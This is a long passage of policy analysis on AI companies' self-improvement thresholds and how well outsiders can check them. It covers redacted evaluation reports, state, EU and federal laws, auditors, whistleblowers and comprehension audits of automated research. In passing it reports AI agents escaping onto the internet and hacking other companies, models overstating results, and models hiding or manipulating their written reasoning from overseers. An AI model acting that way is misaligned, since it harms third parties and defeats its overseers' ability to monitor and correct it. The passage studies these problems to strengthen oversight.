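The final step took eight days, and less than three months had passed since the August report. Anthropic said it based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It added that the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

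These statements are compatible, because the acceleration test allows Anthropic to act on expectations. This is sensible, since benchmarks measure models that already exist, and a company that waited for the results would always decide late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The material Anthropic had removed from METR's report also included forecasts for future models.

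Anthropic must get a full external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it has concluded crosses this threshold. The determination leaves unclear whether that rule applies yet, because it may not if the company has crossed the threshold but none of its present models has. The separate plan for the threshold also calls for externally reviewed reports, so whether the rule applies will matter only if Anthropic reads its obligations narrowly.

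### The company measures its own line

The people who decide whether a company has crossed its threshold have an incentive to say it hasn't, because crossing it brings extra work, unwelcome attention and perhaps pressure to slow down. The two August versions illustrate the problem, since Anthropic shared its doubts with METR but gave the public only the more reassuring account.

The company can also rewrite the test. Anthropic's July revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August report. The main case it excluded, in which progress stays steady, didn't resemble Anthropic's situation, so the revision probably didn't determine the result. Anthropic also published the changes and its reasons. Still, a company that changes a threshold when it is close to it should expect suspicion.

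*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI. It notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers but not for self-improvement. It also argues that OpenAI hasn't explained which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level, or what would count as a superhuman research scientist, given that models already surpass people at some narrow tasks. If neither the threshold nor the safeguards are clear, the requirement to halt depends heavily on how OpenAI interprets it.

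Self-interest can also lead a company to disclose that it has met a threshold. Anthropic did so in a securities filing shortly before selling shares. A company in that position might want to impress investors, and it also risks legal trouble if it leaves out something important. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item that relays the Financial Times, described the news on 19 November as Anthropic activating part of its safety policy.

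### A sharp line through an uncertain number

A second problem is measurement error, which would remain even if every company were honest. Suppose a company's estimate of its speed-up is typically off by 0.3, which is about what METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies. If the company measures 1.97, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. It would have to measure about 2.5 to be 95% sure that it had passed the threshold of 2, or about 1.5 to be 95% sure that it hadn't.

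At any reading between 1.5 and 2.5, people could honestly disagree about whether the company has crossed the line. If the speed-up grew by 10% a month, the company would spend more than five months in that range. During that time, whether it acts depends on whether someone must prove that the line has been crossed or that it hasn't. A company that acts unless it is sure it hasn't crossed the line will act at 1.5, five months before one that waits until it is sure it has, at 2.5.

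In 2024, Anthropic began requiring itself to make a positive case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. A value of 1.97 is not far from a threshold of 2. Anthropic's current policy requires it only to discuss whether it believes it has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI has used the more cautious standard for cyberattacks. Without waiting for certainty, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. But even a dramatic event may not settle whether a model has reached the threshold. Earlier, after an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that OpenAI owed the public an explanation if this didn't count as Critical. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026)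 also reports the opposing view that the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. More precise measurement wouldn't have resolved this disagreement, because it was about what the threshold's wording meant.

### Why a published line still helps

Outsiders can hold a company to a threshold only if they know what it is. METR's research-speed estimate of 1.97 was newsworthy because Anthropic had already named 2 as its threshold. Otherwise, 1.97 would have been just another estimate in the private report, and nobody could have said that the public version left out how close the company was to the threshold. Cotra had not seen METR's unredacted report, but she compared the published one with Anthropic's policy and concluded, four days before the company announced it, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

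This check is limited by the information available. Cotra could compare the policy with METR's findings because Anthropic had given METR access. Applying OpenAI's fivefold test would require knowing when OpenAI's staff got each new generation of models, including any that the public never saw.

METR's review also shows why crossing a threshold can matter even when there is no visible disaster. METR could consider the July models low-risk and still think they might have crossed the line, because a warning is meant to leave time to prepare. Whether the company uses that time is a harder question. Anthropic had one of its promised safeguards ready before it declared the threshold met, but it was still evaluating what that implied when it made the declaration.

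A company could reduce the pressure on any single threshold by setting several. Anthropic's policy leaves room for earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. At a speed-up of 1.5, for example, a company might begin monthly measurements and bring in an outside reviewer. Staff would have less reason to resist these steps, because taking them unnecessarily would do little harm, and the company would have better data by the time it had to decide whether the pace of progress had doubled.

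## Laws, outside auditors and staff who speak up

When a company sets its own threshold and measures itself against it, an independent check has to come from a government, an auditor or an employee willing to defy the company. To guard against runaway self-improvement, someone outside management would have to see the process early and have the power to halt it. No check in place on 5 December 2026 met both conditions.

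| Check | Status | Would anyone outside management see it? | How soon? | Could they order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Partly, through summaries of risks from internal use | About every three months | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Partly, on similar terms | Similar | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | Partly, for models meant for the European market | Early notice of a large training run, but details mostly at release | Only of sales in the EU |
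| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December | Depends on the access each company grants | Unclear | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | Probably, at the largest companies | Auditors could look at any time | Yes, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | Depends on the evaluators' access | Unclear | Only by convincing a court |
| Evaluators inside the company | Voluntary | Yes, while the company cooperates | Weeks or months | No |
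| Parliamentary committee | Anthropic refused its first request | Only what the company hands over | After the event | No |
| Staff | Some legal protection | Yes, if they still follow the work | Probably first | No, but they can refuse to help or go public |

### Laws already passed

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) says that a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before making it available to third parties. A model that never leaves the company, like Anthropic's Model 2, needs no such report.

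California's legislators closed part of this gap with SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the safety framework each large developer must publish also has to cover internal use.

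The company still does the assessment, and the state gets only a summary. According to Plural Policy's digest of the law, these submissions are exempt from public-records requests. So a state official might learn of an acceleration in research months before the public does, or might receive a few reassuring paragraphs that nobody else can check against the evidence. Quarterly summaries, like Anthropic's own risk reports, could arrive too late if research sped up sharply.

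SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to break their published promises. They must comply with their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of these developers, and the law gives nobody the power to stop a training run.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it to follow SB 53 closely, so it should also cover risks from internal use. An early draft required companies to hire outside auditors, but that clause was removed before the governor signed the bill, according to Irwin (2026), *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. In July 2026, Illinois passed an audit law under which companies are judged against their own promises. An auditor there could check whether a company had measured its research speed as it said it would,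 but couldn't require a lower threshold.

The EU AI Act applies to smaller models than California's law does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, so the Commission could hear about a large training run before it ends. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start enforcing them in August 2026.

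A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how to meet the duties. Under the code, developers should assess risks during development as well as at release, and the capabilities they should consider include self-improvement and the automation of AI research. Developers send the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report by the time a model goes on the market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with SB 53, which relies more on public disclosure.

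The EU rules may not apply to a model that is never released. The Act covers models placed on the EU market and exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble excludes models that a company uses for purely internal purposes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Lawyers could argue either way about a model used only for AI research in California. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, which would cost the company sales but not stop its research.

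### Fast research is not an "incident"

All these laws mainly address disasters, and a runaway process might not look like a disaster until late. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill before Congress, defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. Under the bill, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the model must contribute by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

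*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four triggers for reporting a "critical safety incident" don't require any harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. But a closed loop that tripled the pace of research without harming anyone might not meet any of these, so the company might not have to report it. If managers could still switch the loop off, the company could argue that it had kept control, even if nobody understood what the loop was doing.

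*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California has yet to address. One remedy would be to require companies to report how fast their research is progressing, even when nothing has gone wrong. A regulator could then ask about a doubling in research speed without first showing that it was dangerous.

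### The White House accord

The main federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is broader than its title suggests because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, and may negotiate access without knowing exactly what an auditor will have to check.

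A company might satisfy the accord with an auditor who sees much less than its own staff do. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible and praises the choice of assessors. But he notes that the agreements fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

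### Two versions of a federal law

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an AI model's development, deployment or internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor with access to unredacted records at any time. An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who could then order a suspension. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

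Once an auditor was convinced, this process could take days. Most of the delay would come earlier, while the auditor gathered evidence, which took METR 11 weeks at Anthropic.

The bill also gives auditors a reason to speak up, although those that depend on their clients for business would still face pressure to please them. An auditor loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

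A secretive company could still escape the audits. The top tier includes only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development. The tier below requires more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. A company that sold nothing and used its models only for research would belong to neither tier, however much it spent, unless its affiliates had enough revenue. It would have to report critical incidents and could receive an emergency order, but no auditor would be there to notice that an order was needed. SB 53 has a similar gap because it also uses a revenue threshold.

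Anthropic circulated a weaker proposal in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), from The Next Web, reports that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order first, and would then have to justify it at an expedited hearing if the company objected. Anthropic's version offers more protection against a politically motivated order, but the FRONTIER Act is better suited to AI self-improvement, which could speed up while lawyers prepared their case.

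Both proposals would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on this in its proposal was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In their summary, its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill, federal reports on internal use would replace California's.

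LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Irwin thinks it is unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in early January. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing another bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until there are enough private auditors.

### What an auditor has to see

A company can easily hide what its large computing sites are doing, even though the sites themselves are hard to hide, so an auditor needs to look inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares this to other industries, where auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. An auditor checking for self-improvement would examine, among other things, the results of unreleased models, how the company divides its compute, and what permissions staff have given to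 AI agents.

Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this overlooks the company's procedures, which matter as much as the model, and the risks of internal use, which can arise long before release. It cites the case in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. This happened much earlier in development, so no test of the finished model could have caught it. An auditor looking for self-improvement has the same problem, because a finished model's scores don't show how much of the development work AI did.

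METR's later investigation of that incident shows that auditors may need high AI usage limits as well as access to documents. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of words or word fragments ("tokens") long, and 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. METR used AI to read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in credits. It repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit, which rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If OpenAI had refused, the reading could have taken up to ten times as long. A company can therefore slow an audit considerably without withholding any documents. METR also had to worry about whether its AI assistants were describing the other agents' behaviour correctly.

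Developers can also withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. However, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of 3 December, a British minister said that the country's AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment.

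### Independence and the right to publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, checking training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

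The point about authority is stronger, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't expel a supervisor for writing an unwelcome report. The social ties are a conflict of interest, but they didn't stop METR from publicly concluding in May that Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research was inadequate.

Written rules on conflicts of interest can miss subtler pressures. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined the standard for independent evaluations set by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. He argues that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. Even without a bribe or threat, an evaluator might soften a report in order to be invited back.

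Others distrust evaluators for political reasons. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Evaluators are therefore suspected both of being too friendly to the companies and of being too alarmed about their products. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer and its compliance auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the profession remained independent.

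An auditor's independence is of little use to the public if the auditor can't publish its findings. METR was at least free to tell readers about the redactions in its assessment of Anthropic, but its earlier reviews were more limited. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR relied on some non-public evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Auditing an uncooperative company would be much harder. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that the reviewers' practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. METR has since gained more access, but it made all its findings about Anthropic at the company's invitation, so they are weaker evidence about whether auditors would catch a company that wanted to deceive them.

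### Too few auditors

Even a good law needs people who can carry it out. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Massachusetts is considering the most demanding scheme so far, which would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months.

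Fully evaluating six AI companies three times a year might, as roughly estimated here, take 50 or more full-time staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's work. Repeating it three times a year at six companies would occupy about ten people full time. But METR studied only the speed of research, and a full evaluation would also cover weapons, cyberattacks, security and the models' aims.

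Even that small number may be hard to find, because the candidates also have to be independent. Most people who understand how a leading company trains its models have worked at one, and may hope to do so again. *Trust but Verify* had 18 writers and advisers. One has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives SB 53 reports. These moves show how few people are available to fill all these roles, though they don't discredit the report.

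Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them. More staff won't help much if they all use tests on which the best models already score near the maximum.

### The British committee's letters

Legislators can also ask a company for information directly. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. He gave the company until 4 December to provide the full report or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

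Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, repeated its argument that publication would help competitors but did not address the redactions one by one. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and called the difficulty of verifying them a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

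Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. This answers much of Anthropic's objection, since METR saw the material without passing it to competitors. Anthropic might still worry about leaks, and MPs would need technical help to interpret the material. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have few practical ways to compel a company headquartered in California to comply.

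US legislators have faced similar limits. In August, members of Congress wrote to Amodei about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked other companies without Anthropic's knowledge, and complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In both cases, legislators knew what to ask for only because someone had already published an account. Writing to a company can get them more detail about a known problem, but is unlikely to reveal one that nobody has reported.

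### Protection for staff

Employees can see what is going on without being invited in. They may notice that agents have finished a month's work in a week, or that a summary for the board leaves out a worrying result. But anyone who reports this risks losing their job and their shares in the company, and perhaps being sued.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the authorities that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports, as BillTrack50 notes. The protection against retaliation covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules chips and spots an unexplained project may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects more employees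 when they report lawbreaking, but it may not cover a report that research is speeding up, because that isn't illegal.

Federal proposals have differed on whether to protect staff who speak up. According to a summary from Rep. Obernolte's office, a June 2026 discussion draft would have banned retaliation against employees and independent contractors. The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, offers no such protection. The bill does not list retaliation among the subjects that states could no longer regulate, so California's rule might survive, but staff in other states could be left without one.

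### Resigning or staying

Some employees have spoken up when they resigned. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and public attention to AI risk surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), from Digital Market Reports, reports that Robinson called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

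On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to resign too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Resignations can draw attention, deprive a company of skilled people and make it harder for the company to claim that its most cautious experts approve of what it is doing. Former employees can also speak without fear of being fired.

But when staff who care about safety leave, the company loses the people most likely to notice a problem and report it. Suppose 100 people know about a secret project. Ten of them care a great deal about safety and each have a 10% chance of speaking up within a year, while the other 90 each have a 0.1% chance. The chance that somebody speaks up is then about 68%. If the ten leave before the project starts and the company replaces them with people like the other 90, the chance falls to just under 10%.

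Robinson's job shows what a company's critics lose when they resign. Whoever leads the writing of safety reports can compare what the company knows with what it publishes, the comparison that outsiders find hardest to make. After resigning, that person can still describe what happened before they left but no longer sees new drafts, and their information goes out of date faster as research speeds up.

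The case for staying depends on people speaking up, and a cautious employee may gradually get used to things that would once have alarmed them. The 10% in the example could shrink every year. But employees can also be heard without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% while continuing to work there, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

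Having outside evaluators work inside an AI company could make it more useful for employees with concerns to stay there. An employee who hesitates to call a regulator or a journalist might talk to a METR researcher in the same office, who could then ask for the relevant records. This would work only if the company let staff speak to evaluators in private and let the evaluators act on what they heard.

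## Whether people can still understand the work

Even with full access, an employee or evaluator can report only what they understand. People can see from a few numbers that progress is fast, but to understand the work, they need to know what changed between one model and the next, why, and what else each change affected. A company could know that its research had doubled in speed even if nobody there could explain how the latest training run differed from the one before.

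Suppose a new model scores well but starts ignoring some instructions. If staff know that an agent replaced a dataset in March, they can test whether that change caused the problem and, if so, undo it. But if agents made thousands of changes that nobody followed, staff have to ask the agents what happened, or go back to an old model and lose months of improvements.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. Oversight capacity is how much oversight the company could achieve with its expertise, staff and monitoring tools.

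Suppose a team's agents produce work that takes 100 hours a week to check. The team's reviewers could do 60 hours, but they are busy with a deadline and do only 40, which leaves a gap of 60 hours. The company could close 20 of those hours immediately by giving the reviewers time. Closing the other 40 would take more reviewers, better tools or fewer agents. Hours are a crude measure, though, because an extra hour is little help to a reviewer who can't follow the mathematics.

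Automation can push each of these quantities in either direction:

| | How automation could widen the gap | How it could narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight needed | Agents produce more code and experiments, may make more errors, and raise the stakes of each decision | AI may come to make fewer errors than people |
| Oversight capacity | Companies employ fewer researchers, who lose hands-on knowledge and find the results harder to follow | Agents leave detailed logs, AI tools help with review, and researchers have more free time |
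| Oversight achieved | Staff stop supervising agents, or check carelessly under time pressure | Companies can monitor agents continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept |

Chan and colleagues note that researchers could spend the free time making models more capable instead of checking, which would create more work to check. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which suggests that the need for checking has grown faster than the capacity for it.

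Hands-on knowledge can also fade without anyone deciding to give it up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The participants were learning something new, so experts may lose less, but experts in AI research also have to keep learning new things. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

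### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Some of the extra lines may be padding, but someone still has to check them.

Suppose 1% of changes are faulty and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the faults. The number of changes then grows from 1,000 to 8,000, but people have time to read only 1,000 of them, chosen at random.

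| | Faults | Caught by AI | Caught by people | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes, all read | 10 | – | 8 | 2 |
| 8,000 changes, 1,000 read | 80 | – | 8 | 72 |
| The same, after an AI reviewer that catches 90% | 80 | 72 | About 1 | About 7 |
| The same, but the AI reviewer can't see half of the faults | 80 | 36 | About 4 | About 40 |

Without an AI reviewer, writing eight times as much code raises the number of undetected faults from 2 to 72, because people leave seven eighths of the changes unread. The AI reviewer cuts that number to about 7. Each change is then less likely to contain an undetected fault than at the start, but the company still has more than three times as many in total. To get back to 2, the AI reviewer would have to catch about 97% of the faults.

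People could also do better than choosing changes at random. If the 1,000 changes they picked contained half of the faults the AI had missed, about 5 faults would escape instead of 7.

The last row of the table is for a reviewer that cannot detect some of the faults the code's author makes. If one model writes the code and a copy of it does the review, the misunderstanding that caused a fault may also keep the copy from detecting it. In this row the reviewer still catches 90% of the faults it can detect, but about 40 escape. A company that tested its reviewer only on faults it can detect would expect only 7 to escape.

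### AI that reviews AI

Anthropic already relies on this kind of review. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, combines automatic tests, AI reviewers and human approval that depends on how risky a change is. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) writes that the team tries to keep human review time as low as it can without increasing incidents or the number of changes it has to undo.

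This is a sensible target for a product, because users complain when it breaks. It is less suitable for research on new models, where a fault can do harm without causing an incident. For example, a mistake that made a safety test slightly too easy might never lead anyone to undo a change. The team could keep cutting review time and understand less and less of the code without either of its two measures rising.

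There is some evidence that AI reviewers find things people miss. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. That is far below the 90% in the example, but these bugs had already got past the company's engineers, so they were probably harder than average to find. The result shows that an AI reviewer can add to human checking, but not how well it would do in place of people.

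Much of the evidence that AI's work is good also comes from AI judges. For example, Anthropic's 76% success rate on the least-specified coding tasks comes from a separate Claude, which counted a session as successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. But a user who doesn't look closely won't make corrections, so the rate could rise partly because people are checking less.

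In its study of research decisions, Anthropic tested whether a judge of this kind was biased towards AI. In 127 cases where the researcher's own choice had been strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. This judge evidently didn't favour AI automatically, but the test couldn't reveal mistakes the judge shared with the other models.

Agents' detailed logs should make their work easier to check than a person's, but only if someone reads them. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, or about 25 hours of agent work. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking it would have just under five minutes for each hour of the agents' work. Over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person may intervene because the output looks wrong,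 without having understood the code.

Some of the most useful logs are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI has tried to reward its reasoning models for their results without rewarding or penalising the reasoning they write out, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide anything in it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports that the company can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. A model's logs and explanations would be even less reliable if it deliberately deceived its overseers than if it made honest mistakes.

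Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that people don't have enough attention to follow as many agents as companies hope to use. Piper expects research leaders to depend on reports written by AI, with each new report arriving almost as soon as they finish the last. The leaders would then read every report but not the work itself. A report is a poor substitute for the work because AI can overstate its results, as models did in Epoch AI's test.

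### Testing whether people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to find out whether people still follow the research. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to the training method, and questions the people responsible for it. They may use AI to find and display their work, but must answer the questions themselves. The meeting comes at short notice and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. It resembles a thesis defence, except that the auditor is checking what the team understood when it approved the work, so anything learned afterwards doesn't count.

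The team doesn't need one person who knows everything. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain it. The required depth varies:

- The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves, and why it made its main decisions.
- It must be familiar with the findings and how it analysed them.
- It need not explain why the model itself behaves as it does, beyond what the field generally knows.

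In one of the paper's invented cases, a system runs many training experiments and automatically passes on the model with the best score. The team explains the design well. When the auditor asks what happens if a run stops early, the leader answers that the system leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where the code does this, and they find that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat finished ones on tests that were never run. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

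A colleague had reviewed every change to this system, so the usual records would have shown nothing wrong. The fault is also in the rule that decides which model to keep, which is the part that matters most for self-improvement.

After a failure, the team would have to pause that work and any release that depended on it, including internal releases, until it had shown an auditor that it understood the work. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release anything and have to withdraw what it had already released. This would limit automation without anyone having to decide how fast is too fast. Agents could do as much work as people could keep up with, but a closed loop that ran without people would fail because nobody at the company could explain the work.

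Current definitions of automation require much less. When Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research, it means that a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do all of this without understanding the results.

### How many audits it would take

Auditors could examine a random sample of the work rather than all of it. If a fraction p of the work would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n randomly chosen pieces is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

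The number of audits needed, unlike the amount of code review, hardly depends on how much work there is. Seventeen audits measure the failure rate in 10,000 pieces of work about as well as in 1,000, so a small team could keep auditing a company whose output was growing eightfold. But the audits would detect only widespread problems and would miss most individual faults. The estimate would also be rough, since one failure in 17 audits would be compatible with a failure rate of 1% or 25%.

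No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take two full-time auditors about three months. The company's staff would spend around 150 hours on it, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. If the pilot found few gaps, it wouldn't show whether staff understood their work or the audits were bad at exposing ignorance.

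### Human review in open-source projects

Leading companies don't publish figures on how well their staff understand AI's work, so Bodkin and colleagues instead studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 and found that the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor almost tripled.

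Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but weighting projects by their number of regular contributors removes this difference.

However, reviewers went from leaving about 4 comments per thousand lines of code in early 2024 to leaving about 1.8 by June 2026 on changes without detectable AI use, and 1.4 on changes with it. If each contributor submits almost three times as much code and each line gets a third to a half as many comments, the total number of comments has barely changed. This calculation is rough because the figures for code and comments cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it fits the earlier example's assumption that people's reading time stays the same while the amount of code multiplies.

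The least reviewed code came from accounts that submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter. The share of their changes that a person reviewed fell from about half to under 30%, while these accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues didn't check whether these accounts used AI.

Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understand less. Agents may write wordier code, or fix the obvious problems before a person sees them. Comments also declined on changes with no sign of AI, perhaps because reviewers were overloaded or because contributors used AI without leaving a trace. Volunteers on public projects also work differently from staff at Anthropic or OpenAI, who have more to lose from a fault and better tools for finding it.

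### Does anyone understand a large system now?

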